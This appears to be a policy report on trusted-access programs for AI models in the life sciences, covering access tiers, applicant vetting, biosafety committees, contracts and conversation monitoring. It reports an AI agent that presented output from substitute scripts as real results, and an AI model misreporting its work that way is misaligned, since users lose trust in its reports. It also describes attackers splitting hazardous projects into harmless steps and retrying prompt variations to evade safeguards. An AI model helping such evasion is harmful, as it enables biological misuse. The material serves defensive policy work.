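| Predicting which variants of a human virus will escape immunity | Approved projects | It helps keep vaccines up to date, but the predictions could also guide the design of a worse virus |
| Toxin design | Approved projects | Drug and antidote developers need it, but they are few enough to review individually |
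| Making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent | Nobody | One wrong admission could contribute to a pandemic |
| Getting around DNA synthesis screening | Nobody | Almost no legitimate work needs it |

Toxin design is the hardest capability to assign to a tier. Toxins don't spread from person to person, which limits the damage and favors opening the topic to all vetted users. But a new toxin might have no antidote and might not appear on any screening list. Requiring project approval is a compromise that a developer could relax after a year or two of experience.

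Closing the last two types to everyone would deny the model's help to scientists who believe that enhancing pathogens under strict containment helps the world prepare for pandemics, and to the few groups that test DNA screening. Both communities are small, so a developer could make separate arrangements with them and leave these capabilities out of a tier that hundreds of organizations might join.

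The access tier assigned to a capability should also change with events. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly is so beneficial then. A developer could follow the same rule and open immune-escape prediction for that pathogen to all vetted users until the outbreak ends.

### Harmless steps and long workflows

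Sorting requests individually catches a dangerous project only if the danger is visible in a single request. An attacker can hide it by splitting the project into pieces. A literature search, a data-analysis script and a question about laboratory equipment might each belong in the "everyone" row, so the developer can place each one correctly and still help with a project it would never have approved.

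Agents make the problem worse because they do the splitting and recombining themselves. SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT agent and found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models, covering background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical help in a single interaction. In separate SecureBio tests, the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a DNA-assembly task and partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to evade an established control and acquire a pathogen.

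When SecureBio asked that agent to use a protein design tool, however, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. But these tests date from 2025, and developers have since connected their models to many more scientific tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that biological tools could reshape biosecurity, particularly when combined with other AI systems.

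Checking more often helps only a little. OpenAI's monitors for ChatGPT agent scanned the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. This catches a dangerous step in the middle of a run, but not ordinary steps that are dangerous in combination. To catch those, the developer has to assess what all the steps in the run would produce together.

A user's history can help decide which requests to allow. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained its current flagship to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An equipment question that would be harmless from a new user may then get a more cautious answer after a month of worrying questions. History is harder to use with vetted virologists, whose ordinary work might regularly look worrying.

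The approved project is probably the best thing to compare a long agent run against. A reviewer who knows that a laboratory is developing a diagnostic test for one virus can notice an agent spending hours on the transmissibility of another, even if no single step would raise concern. This is a reason to require project approval for long agent runs on dangerous pathogens, even when a vetted user could request each task separately. Project approval won't stop an attacker who splits the work among different developers, since each would see only its own part.

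## Deciding which people and institutions qualify

An applicant's identity is the easiest thing to establish, followed by their affiliation. It is harder to establish that their purpose is legitimate and that their institution can keep the access secure. A government ID establishes identity unless it is a good forgery. The developer should confirm affiliation directly with the university, because an institutional email address may belong to a former student or be used by someone who stole a password. To judge purpose, the developer can check whether the project suits the laboratory, who funds it and whether a biosafety committee has approved it, but these checks don't reveal what the applicant intends. Security depends on what the institution does after the developer grants access, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, so the developer has to base its decision on the institution's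 policies and promises.

Strong evidence that an applicant meets one requirement is little evidence that they meet the others. For example, a famous virologist might use a weak password, or a company with good security might want access for a harmful purpose. An identity check is useful even when it reveals nothing about the applicant's purpose, because it helps the developer recognize a rejected applicant who tries again.

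### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI publishes four requirements for the tier that covers its ordinary models. The application must be accurate and complete. The applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply must be verifiable. The research purpose must be consistent with the institution's mission, and the applicant must be willing to supply more documents on request.

In the attached terms, OpenAI asks the customer to warrant that it has three security controls: misconduct policies with a reporting channel, basic protections against insider risk, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. OpenAI's examples of insider-risk protections include periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A false statement is a material breach of contract, which should worry a drug company with assets and a reputation but won't deter someone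 planning a biological attack.

OpenAI judges applicants for GPT-Rosalind on three principles, which OpenAI's *Request access* form for the research preview explains in some detail:

- **Beneficial use** means legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science or strengthening biodefense.
- **Strong governance and safety oversight** means clear processes for compliance and reporting misconduct, controls against insider risk and misuse, and one person accountable for safety.
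- **Controlled access and security** means that only people with a defined, approved need get the model, that they get no more access than they need, and that the organization promptly removes access and protects accounts from compromise.

After submitting the form, the applicant completes a government ID check and provides basic business information. The ID check identifies the applicant, who is applying on behalf of an organization and may never use the model.

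Unlike the other two tests, the public-benefit test concerns the value of the research more than its danger. A company that engineers enzymes for cosmetics might be no more likely to misuse GPT-Rosalind than a vaccine maker, but it would have a weaker case for access under this test. The test was a reasonable way to ration places in a small preview, but it is harder to justify as a safety measure now that OpenAI accepts eligible organizations worldwide.

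Most of the controls on these two lists are not specific to laboratories, and neither list mentions laboratory containment or approval by a biosafety committee. OpenAI named biosafety controls among the things it considers for the older Special Access Program. Its reviewers may still ask about them, since they can request any document, but a laboratory preparing an application would not learn from the newer lists that its biosafety record matters.

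### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic has published less about how it decides who qualifies. Its enforcement policy makes admission to the Life Sciences Verification Program subject to "program-specific eligibility criteria" but doesn't list them. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions depended on an organization's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy, and the newer program probably uses these criteria too. These criteria don't include the purpose of the individual project, which OpenAI requires applicants to describe.

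Anthropic is much more specific about computer security. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides access into three tiers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can enter each. Defense Access is for teams that protect systems they own or maintain, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may also qualify. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks and is open to internal teams, government teams and security testing firms, but not currently to individuals. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access, which covers systems such as power grids.

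The access tier can greatly affect how much a model does for a user. In Anthropic's 50 trials of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of multistage cyber operations, the model completed four under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. It makes sense to ask applicants for more evidence before granting the higher tier, and a biology program could likewise raise its requirements with the hazard.

The criteria for vetting security testers are harder to apply to biologists. A security tester can show written permission from the owner of the system she wants to attack, which does much to make the work legitimate, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. Track records are also less informative in biology. A history of reported vulnerabilities shows that someone found dangerous flaws and disclosed them so they could be fixed, whereas a list of virology papers mostly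 shows skill, which a dangerous applicant might also have.

### People, laboratories, organizations and projects

A developer can admit a person, a laboratory, a whole organization or a single project, and each choice makes some mistakes more likely.

A developer that admits individuals can examine each one and doesn't exclude people for working at an obscure institution. But it may admit a well-documented person who has no one nearby to notice if she starts doing something alarming. It also has to repeat the vetting for every new colleague.

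Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers laboratories discounted subscriptions without relaxing any safeguards. A verified principal investigator, the scientist who runs a laboratory, can add students, postdocs and other researchers, up to 25 seats in total. The same arrangement would be convenient for trusted access, since the head of a laboratory knows who works there and on what. The typical mistake would be to treat her word as a background check, because she may have met a new postdoc only a month ago and wants him to be productive quickly.

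Admitting a whole organization brings in its lawyers, security staff and biosafety office, but can extend trust to people who haven't earned it. A large university has thousands of members with no need for virology help. OpenAI requires each GPT-Rosalind user to have a defined need, which reduces this problem if universities enforce the rule. Some careful laboratories, however, can't get access because their universities have poor central controls.

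Project approval relies on the applicant's own description, so it works best when combined with one of the other units. For example, the developer can approve an organization based on its security, let the organization name the users, and then ask for a project description only from users who need the most hazardous capabilities.

### How many attackers get through

Suppose 10,000 people apply and five are malicious. If the checks catch 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the honest ones, they refuse four malicious applicants and about 500 honest ones, and let one malicious applicant in. So even with fairly good checks, a refused applicant is about 125 times as likely to be honest as malicious.

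The table varies the two rates. All of the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such groups of applicants.

| Malicious applicants caught | Honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Honest people refused | Honest refusals per attacker refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 2 | 100 | 33 |
| 80% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 80% | 5% | 1 | 500 | 125 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.25 | 1,999 | 421 |
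| 20% | 5% | 4 | 500 | 500 |

Moving from the 80 and 5 percent check to the 95 and 20 percent check keeps out another 0.75 attackers on average and refuses about 1,500 more honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the capability. In the earlier invented example, access was worth $1,000 to each honest user and each attacker added $10 million in expected damage. The looser check then gives about $9.5 million in benefit and $10 million in expected damage, a small net loss. The stricter check gives $8 million in benefit and $2.5 million in expected damage. But if access is worth $100,000 to each honest user, the stricter check gives up about $150 million in research value to avoid $7.5 million in expected damage. A single standard will therefore be too strict for some tiers and too loose for others.

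The most worrying attackers are those in the last row of the table, who have genuine jobs, degrees and laboratories and so look like the researchers the program is meant to serve. Extra paperwork may lead the program to refuse more honest applicants without catching many more of these attackers.

Averages also make the checks look safer than they are. If each of five attackers independently has an 80 percent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one gets in is about two in three. At 95 percent, it is still nearly one in four. An attacker who can apply three times under different names, with an independent review each time, has almost a 50 percent chance of passing the 80 percent check at least once.

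*Anthropic Park*, an essay by Wain-Hobson for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, quotes a case from Anthropic's September misuse report in which the operator of banned accounts regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Those were consumer accounts, which are much easier to open than vetted ones, but the case is still a reason for developers to check new applications against old refusals.

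Nobody knows whether five in 10,000 is close to the real rate. Public checks may discourage some attackers from applying, while the promise of a less restricted model may attract others. The developer can't learn the rate from its own records, because the attackers it admits by mistake look like ordinary customers until it catches them.

### Hard cases

Suppose three scientists start a biotech company to develop an antiviral. It has no products or compliance department, and its paperwork looks much like that of a shell company set up to get access. OpenAI's controls are also hard to apply to a firm this small, since the person who watches for insider threats may be one of the three founders. Incorporation papers and a website prove little because anyone can buy them. Confirmation from the founders' former employers, an investor who has examined the science, and a lease in a shared laboratory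 whose biosafety officer knows the project are harder to fake. A firm with all of these should qualify for a general vetted tier. The AI developer could reasonably withhold access for work on pandemic viruses until someone outside the founding team oversees it.

Some researchers who apply as individuals do have an institution. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher complains that universities in some countries can't afford an OpenAI account, so their scientists pay for their own, and suggests that OpenAI accept an institutional ID, email address or website as proof of identity. Another user, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, also found it difficult to get access as an individual. Two complaints are little evidence of how common the problem is. The proposed evidence would be enough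 to establish identity and affiliation, but not to show that the university knows about the project or will supervise it. A letter from the department and its biosafety officer could confirm both without the university buying anything.

A researcher with no institution is harder to approve, because nobody is in place to report a problem or close the account. NTI argues that access to biological tools should balance security with equity, and that offering a tool through an API with suitable oversight can widen access. The developer could follow that advice by giving such a researcher closely monitored access to the less hazardous capabilities. For the more hazardous ones, she would need a host laboratory willing to take responsibility for her.

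Contract laboratories run experiments for paying clients, so the purpose of the work belongs to someone the developer hasn't vetted. A project can easily be "consistent with" the laboratory's mission when that mission is to do what clients order. Anthropic excludes contract research organizations from its discounted plan, but it also excludes all for-profit companies, so the rule is presumably about who deserves a subsidy. For trusted access, the developer could approve the laboratory's security once and require the client's name and purpose for each hazardous project. The developer should base its decision on whether the laboratory checks its own clients and turns some away. A laboratory that promises its clients anonymity even from the developer shouldn't get help with hazardous work.

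Armies have good reasons to develop vaccines and treatments, since soldiers get sick and may face biological attack. A military affiliation therefore doesn't determine whether an applicant should qualify, but it does make a wrong approval more dangerous, because a state program has the money and staff to use what it learns. The case that Wain-Hobson quotes involved a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military research institute, and Anthropic gave that affiliation as one reason for its concern.

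Wain-Hobson concludes that the only reason to do such research today is to threaten or do harm. That overstates the evidence, since some scientists defend similar experiments as preparation for natural outbreaks. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic's findings on biological misuse also met some skepticism. The mismatch between the civilian description and the military site is suspicious whatever one thinks of the science. A developer should ask a military applicant which command funds the work, whether the results will be published, and whether a civilian health authority can confirm its purpose. An institute that discloses its military ties and wants help with a diagnostic test has a much better case than one that hides them and wants a more transmissible virus. If the developer can't verify the answers in a foreign country, it should refuse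 access to the hazardous capabilities.

A doctoral student might spend six months in an approved laboratory abroad, where her hosts control her account but only her home university has her records. If access is granted to the laboratory as a whole, its head might add her in a few minutes and forget to remove her. The host should confirm her status with her home university, name the approved project she will join, and set the account to expire on the day her visit ends. Access to any project more hazardous than the rest of her group's work should require separate approval.

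OpenAI's customers have to report material changes, but it is hard to decide which changes to a research project are material because research changes all the time. A virologist who moves from one influenza diagnostic to another hardly changes the risk. If she starts studying why one strain spreads better than another, the risk changes even though the virus is the same. She should submit a short amendment naming the organism, the methods and the result she wants, along with any new biosafety approval. Her identity and her university's security don't need checking again.

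A researcher who changes employers should be reviewed again. In an approval letter for its cyber program, Anthropic (2026) told a customer that approval applied only to the organization ID in the letter and would not carry over to a personal workspace or a new organization. That rule is right for biology too, because the controls at a researcher's old university no longer cover her after she leaves. The new institution could still use her earlier approval as evidence about her, which would make the second review faster.

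### Refusals and appeals

OpenAI tells applicants little about refusals. On the GPT-Rosalind preview form, it said only that an organization it could not admit "may be eligible for future access". Its terms for the ordinary models let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion and contain no route for appeal. OpenAI gives no deadline for a decision on either form.

No developer appears to publish an appeals procedure for biology access. Under the official rules of Anthropic's AI for Science credits program, the company's decisions are "final and binding", which suggests that it prefers not to have them appealed. Such a rule is normal for a grant competition, where most applicants lose and can try elsewhere, but it would be harsher for a toxicologist who can't use the model for her ordinary work without approval.

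In its cyber program, Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days and warns that Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. Organizations that qualify for Red Team Access get Defense Access during the review. A biology program could similarly allow enzyme engineering, for example, while it reviews a request to work on pandemic viruses. Anthropic also says that a blocked request is not by itself a violation of its usage policy. Developers should likewise explain that a refused application does not by itself imply wrongdoing, since a university might otherwise wonder whether its scientist is under suspicion.

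Developers need to be vague about a refusal only when it is based on suspicion. An attacker who learns that the reviewers doubted his employment history can prepare a more convincing one. But many refusals probably have ordinary causes, such as a missing document, a country the program doesn't cover or a company with no one responsible for access. Developers could safely give those reasons, and applicants could then fix the problem or stop applying.

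In the base-rate example, the check that catches 80 percent of attackers and wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest applicants turned away about 500 honest applicants and four attackers. If all of them appeal, and a more careful reviewer reinstates 90 percent of the honest applicants and 10 percent of the attackers, about 450 honest researchers get in, along with 0.4 attackers on average. At $10 million in expected damage per attacker, the appeals are worthwhile if access is worth more than about $9,000 to each researcher. Access is easily worth that much to the vaccine teams in the earlier example, but not to casual users.

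These results depend on the second reviewer knowing something the first one didn't. If both read the same form, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistake. In a useful appeal, the second reviewer would gather new evidence, for example by calling the biosafety officer who has inspected the laboratory.

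## Delegating the vetting to universities and biosafety committees

The biosafety officer who inspects a laboratory knows things that an AI company can't learn from a form, such as whether the postdoc on the application really works there. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that developers should use this knowledge. Universities already examine researchers when hiring them, training them and reviewing their experiments, so a developer could vet the university and let it vouch for its own people. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who a client is before providing services. The proposal was written for biological design tools, but the reasoning also applies to general models.

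Large AI developers could hire enough staff to vet applicants themselves. If a reviewer spent two hours on each of 10,000 applicants, the work would take about ten full-time reviewers a year, which OpenAI could easily afford but a small academic group that releases a protein design tool could not. But these reviewers would be judging laboratories they had never visited, which is a stronger reason to delegate than lack of staff. Manufacturers of synthetic DNA have the same problem, and according to NTI they often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer before filling a high-risk order.

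Delegation also spreads the blame for misuse. Feldman and colleagues count this as an advantage for developers, because misuse would trace back to the institution as well as the user. But sharing the blame also gives developers a reason to accept an institution's signature without asking what the signer checked.

### What a biosafety committee reviews

In the United States, the obvious body to do the vetting is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Its legal basis is the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made artificially). NIH (2026) describes compliance as a condition of its funding in a comparison of its current and proposed rules, so a biotech company that takes no NIH money has no duty under the Guidelines to have a committee.

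An IBC needs at least five members who together understand the technology and can judge its risks to public health and the environment. The Guidelines, as quoted in University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*, require at least two members to come from outside the institution. A scientist planning an experiment that the Guidelines cover submits a protocol, and the members decide what containment the experiment needs and whether her laboratory can provide it.

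Committee approval can take a couple of months. In Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for fiscal 2022, the median time from submission to full-committee approval was between 53 and 59 days in each quarter. Minor amendments took a day or two. One university's figures can't represent the country. Few institutions seem to manage their committees' speed closely. In a survey by Advarra, a company that sells biosafety reviews, 88 percent of respondents with an institutional biosafety committee had no turnaround goal or performance metrics for it.

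If the laboratory work already has approval, the developer only needs to see that approval, and the researcher doesn't have to wait for another committee meeting.

### What the committee doesn't see

The woman whose virus grows poorly in cell culture may not need a committee's review. If nobody has modified the virus genetically, the current Guidelines don't require one, although some universities review such experiments anyway. NIH has proposed a replacement policy that would cover unmodified agents that cause human disease. But it would drop genetically modified plants and would not cover plant pathogens that are harmless to people, so an IBC might never review a project that could endanger crops.

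Computational work is a larger gap. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers research "in laboratory settings". Its definition of novel organisms includes some made with the help of AI, but the committee's review begins when someone proposes laboratory work with one. A computational biologist who spends a year designing virus variants on a computer may have no protocol to show a developer, even though her access could be more dangerous than her colleagues'.

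Under the draft, committee members assess the "training, and expertise of personnel", not their character. The assessment shows whether a researcher can handle a pathogen safely but, like a list of virology papers, it doesn't show a developer what she intends.

NIH's draft allows institutions to give an IBC duties outside the policy's scope, which could include reviewing requests for AI access. But the committee may not have time. At Seoul National University, the IBC had 12 members and one administrator for about 200 new protocols a year, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. A few hundred AI requests would more than double that caseload.

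### Dual-use committees and personnel checks

An IBC is mainly concerned with accidents. A separate committee handles dual-use review, which considers whether the results of research could cause wider harm. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 calls this committee an institutional review entity. It must have at least five members with enough scientific knowledge to review the work and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and IBC members but doesn't require either.

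The principal investigator makes the first judgment, attesting in writing before she applies for federal money whether her research could produce one of the dangerous outcomes the policy lists. If it might, she and the review entity weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they also write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous, with safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. A federal board then aims to make its recommendation within 90 days.

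This procedure depends heavily on the investigator's honesty, so the board may randomly audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. A deliberately false attestation can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. An AI developer could also use random audits, which would take much less work than examining every application closely.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, is the closest thing to an official check on individuals. Feldman and colleagues explain that federal law lists the agents and determines who may not have access to them, while institutions register, appoint a responsible official and decide which of their people get access, using security risk assessments that go through the Department of Justice. A developer could accept this clearance as strong evidence of identity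 and the absence of a legal bar. But people get it only to work with the listed agents, so the computational biologist probably wouldn't have it.

### Rules in transition

Universities had prepared for a different dual-use policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The replacement came more than ten months late, and many universities may not have a review entity that meets its requirements until the January 2027 deadline. A developer that required approval from such an entity today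 would turn away institutions that are following the rules.

NIH is keeping projects with the potential for dangerous gain-of-function on pause until it sets its own requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. A vaccine team with a paused project could pass a developer's checks and still be unable to use the model's advice in the laboratory.

NIH's reform of the biosafety committees is at an earlier stage. NIH released the draft policy on August 19, 2026, and is taking comments until October 19. It planned to publish a final version this fall (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026), and the policy would take effect six months after publication. Until then, the existing Guidelines apply.

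The draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work, which now has to go to the full committee. In March, ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, had asked for full review of work with the most dangerous agents and of novel or complex procedures, with a lighter process for routine experiments. Approving lower-risk work this way could free some time for AI requests, but the new duty to review work with unmodified pathogens would use up some of it.

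The draft would also make committees easier for a developer to check. Since June 2025, IBCs have had to post their meeting minutes online. NIH now proposes that they also post incident reports and a current membership list, and that institutions get NIH approval of a written assurance of compliance at least every four years. A developer could look these up without asking the applicant.

### Three ways to delegate

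An institution can vouch for its researchers while the developer keeps the final decision. OpenAI uses this arrangement in the tier for its ordinary models. The research has to be "institutionally authorized", and the person who signs the form must have obtained every internal approval the university requires. OpenAI doesn't specify which approvals, so one university might send the form to its biosafety committee while another might treat it as a software purchase.

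The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses its approved access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that can't legally accept this, which may include some state universities, are exempt. Having to pay for a small incident gives the customer a reason to be careful. But no university could pay for the damage from an epidemic, so the clause can't ensure compensation for the harm the program is mainly meant to prevent.

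Feldman and colleagues would add a stronger penalty. If an institution repeatedly vouched for problem users, every researcher there could lose access, and developers would share lists of those they had excluded. The whole university could then lose access to several companies' models because of repeated careless approvals in one department.

Another option is to verify a principal investigator and let her add the members of her laboratory, as Anthropic does in its discounted team plan for scientists. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. But the investigator benefits from the access she grants. NIH's draft would prevent a similar conflict of interest by keeping committee members from helping to approve projects they expect to work on. The investigator might also be the only person who had accepted responsibility if something went wrong. These problems matter less in Anthropic's plan,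 which leaves the safeguards in place. If safeguards are relaxed, someone outside the laboratory should approve the investigator's list of members.

The third possibility is for an accredited outside body to certify researchers or institutions for several developers at once. OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe such a body in their programs, but companies already sell outside biosafety review. Advarra's *IBC services* claims that the company is the registered biosafety committee for more than 1,500 clinical research sites and finishes reviews within ten days. NTI similarly proposes shared platforms that would check users for many biological tools, though the people it interviewed expected the platforms to be expensive.

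A shared certifier could still greatly reduce the number of reviews. If 400 universities each applied to five developers, the developers would conduct 2,000 institutional reviews, while a shared certifier would conduct 400. But one mistaken certificate would give an institution access to all five developers' models. A certifier that depends on fees from applicants would also have a commercial reason to approve them. Developers could pay the fees instead and make the certifier liable for negligent checks, but the certifier's insurer would probably exclude catastrophic losses.

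| Arrangement | Who bears liability | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution vouches, developer decides | Mostly the institution, under OpenAI's terms | Staff time at both | An official signs without understanding the research |
| Principal investigator adds members | Whoever signed the contract, perhaps only the investigator | Very low | She admits someone she barely knows |
| Accredited body certifies | Depends on its contracts and insurance | High to set up, lower for each review | One mistake spreads to every developer |

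### A request from laboratory to developer

Suppose a postdoc plans to add a harmless marker gene to an influenza virus so her group can test vaccine candidates faster. She wants help with the experiments from an AI model, but the public version doesn't provide it.

She submits her laboratory protocol on October 12, 2026. Her university's committee follows the calendar in *Institutional Biosafety Committee*, a page from UAMS, an Arkansas medical school. The UAMS committee meets on the first Friday of each month and closes its agenda two weeks before each meeting. If her protocol is complete by October 23, her committee can discuss it on November 6. If she supplies a missing document three days late, she waits until December 4. At Indiana's typical pace, she would have approval in early December.

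The approval covers the virus, the gene, the containment level and the training of the people involved, but not the researcher's use of an AI model. To cover that use, the biosafety officer writes a short statement naming the users, the protocol and the parts of the work that need the model. An official who can sign for the university then submits the developer's form.

The developer's reviewer finds the protocol in the committee's public minutes and calls the biosafety officer on a number from the university's website, because an impostor could have supplied the number on the form. He then compares the request with the protocol, which covers growing this influenza virus but not making it spread between mammals. He approves three users for help with growing the virus and sets their access to end when the protocol does.

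In spring, the postdoc wants to grow the virus in cells from a different species, which could change what it infects. Her supervisor has to take the change to the biosafety committee and consider whether the work now falls under the dual-use policy. The developer should wait for their answer before extending access.

By this point the developer has good evidence that the project is real and that the postdoc is qualified to do it, though it still knows little about her intentions. Her supervisor may know more, but he also wants the results.

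### The case against delegation

Universities benefit from the research they would be vetting, through grants, patents and prestige. Committee members may also have to judge colleagues who will later be in a position to do the same to them. NIH's draft bars members from deciding on projects in which they have a conflict of interest, but people can be lenient toward a friend even with no stake in his work. The two outside members help somewhat, though they may not know enough virology to challenge the others.

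Supporters reply that the threat of losing access would make institutions vet researchers honestly. But a university that could lose every researcher's access over one bad user also has a strong reason not to report that user. NIH's draft addresses a similar problem in laboratory safety. It would let institutions send confidential reports of near misses to a new data center, and NIH could not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or a release. A developer could likewise promise not to punish an institution that promptly reports a problem user.

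The quality of oversight also varies. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, describes "vast differences" among American committees and programs. In an anonymous comment to ABSA International, one member complained of "wildly" different interpretations of laboratory safety, even among institutions working with the same agents. The association wants committees to have clear authority and funding comparable to those that oversee human and animal research. Developers don't have to wait for these changes, because they can choose which committees to trust. Public minutes will help them choose, but a short list of incidents could mean either that a laboratory is careful or that it doesn't report much.

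Delegation works worst when the institution is the danger. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, which would vouch for its own staff. The military institute in Anthropic's chikungunya case might also have vouched for its staff. The developer therefore has to investigate the institution independently and keep checking some of its users. If the university and the developer each catch 80 percent of attackers, and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent get past both, compared with 20 percent if the developer relies on the university's approval alone.

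Many countries have no equivalent of the American system, and a developer may not know how to judge the committees that do exist. NTI warns that common tests of legitimacy favor rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a trusted institution could sponsor an outside researcher and take responsibility for her. This would help a scientist in Nairobi who already has a collaborator in Boston, but would also let the Boston laboratory decide whether she can work. The developer should therefore offer her a direct route as well. Universities with good committees would do much of the checking for their own researchers, leaving the developer's reviewers more time to call her colleagues and learn how her laboratory operates.

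## Use agreements, monitoring, audit and revocation

A developer learns of misuse at an approved laboratory either from the laboratory's own report or by noticing it in the conversations. OpenAI has published a seven-clause contract addendum that requires vetted biology customers of its ordinary models to report misuse. Its GPT-Rosalind form contains the same insider-risk, notice and suspension clauses. Anthropic has published less about its contract with life scientists but more about how it monitors them.

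### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

Clause 1 defines the program. In clause 2, the customer warrants that its application is true and promises to report material changes. But failing to report any change in writing is a material breach, and the person signing also promises to report errors "immediately". A laboratory may therefore be in breach if the contact person on its form leaves and nobody tells OpenAI. This gives honest customers a reason to keep the form current. The clause helps against a dishonest customer only after OpenAI discovers the lie. OpenAI can then end access because a statement was false, without proving that anyone meant harm.

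Clause 3 limits the customer to the research described in its approved application. This discourages side projects and lets a reviewer check requests against that application, but it can't expose an attacker whose requests fit the project.

For clause 4, the customer checks boxes to confirm that it has the required security controls, including a named person who oversees the access. OpenAI's examples of controls include separation of duties, which could mean that the person who creates accounts isn't the one who reviews how people use them. Employees who expect a colleague to review their use are less likely to misuse the model. But a checked box is no evidence that anyone does the reviewing, and the named person is well placed to hide their own misuse. That person may be useful to OpenAI mainly as a contact.

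The same clause gives the customer 24 hours to report suspected or actual misuse, unauthorized access or any violation of the terms. Because suspicion is enough, a university can't wait for its lawyers to finish an investigation before reporting. OpenAI's wording is unclear about whether the 24 hours run from the incident or from its discovery, but if they run from the incident, no customer could meet the deadline for one discovered months later. A bigger weakness is that a laboratory that doesn't check its logs may have no suspicions to report.

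Clause 5 lets OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or add conditions for keeping it. OpenAI can therefore act on a possible pandemic threat before it has proof. But a customer that reports a problem may lose access the same day, which is another reason to promise leniency for prompt reports.

Clause 6, the indemnity, covers "any use" of the approved credentials that violates the terms, so the customer probably has to pay even if a thief used them. OpenAI's general contract caps most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but exempts indemnities from the cap. A company that spends $50,000 a year on the model could owe millions, which should make its managers care about who has the passwords. However, the clause can't reveal misuse, and it protects OpenAI more than the public. Third parties have no rights under the general contract,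 so anyone harmed would have to sue under ordinary law.

Clause 7 lets OpenAI change the terms by posting a new version on the application page, normally with immediate effect. After an incident, OpenAI could tighten the rules for every customer in an afternoon, but a laboratory could violate a new rule before it has had time to read it.

### Inspections and appeals

The addendum doesn't appear to give OpenAI a right to inspect a laboratory, interview its staff or read its records. The May 2025 version of the general contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement, doesn't provide one either. Its only audit provision lets the customer ask once a year for reports on OpenAI's own security. OpenAI could still use clause 5 to demand a visit as a condition of continued access. That is weaker than a right to inspect, because a laboratory with something to hide can refuse and leave the program.

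Auditing the account would be cheaper than visiting the laboratory, and probably more informative about misuse of the model. An auditor could compare the list of users with the current staff list, then read a random sample of sessions to see whether they fit the approved project. If a laboratory has 5,000 sessions in a year and 100 of them are off-project, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one off-project session. If a careful insider has used only five sessions for a weapons project, the chance of sampling any of those five is about 10 percent, and the auditor might not recognize the session if she read it. Random audits are good at finding sloppy laboratories, but finding that insider requires monitoring every session.

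The addendum doesn't mention appeals, but the general contract gives a suspended customer some protection. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension, to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and to restore service promptly once it verifies that the customer has fixed the problem. The contract also incorporates OpenAI's Usage Policies, which include an appeals process, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. If 60 days of informal talks fail, either side can begin arbitration. It is unclear how much of this would help a laboratory that loses only its relaxed safeguards and keeps its ordinary account, since clause 5 leaves that decision to OpenAI.

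### Monitoring when the blocks are off

The developer can review a vetted user's past conversations only if someone has kept them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has required 30 days of storage for Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, since June 9, 2026. One of its reasons is to catch attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that discards each request immediately after reading it can't detect that pattern.

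By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

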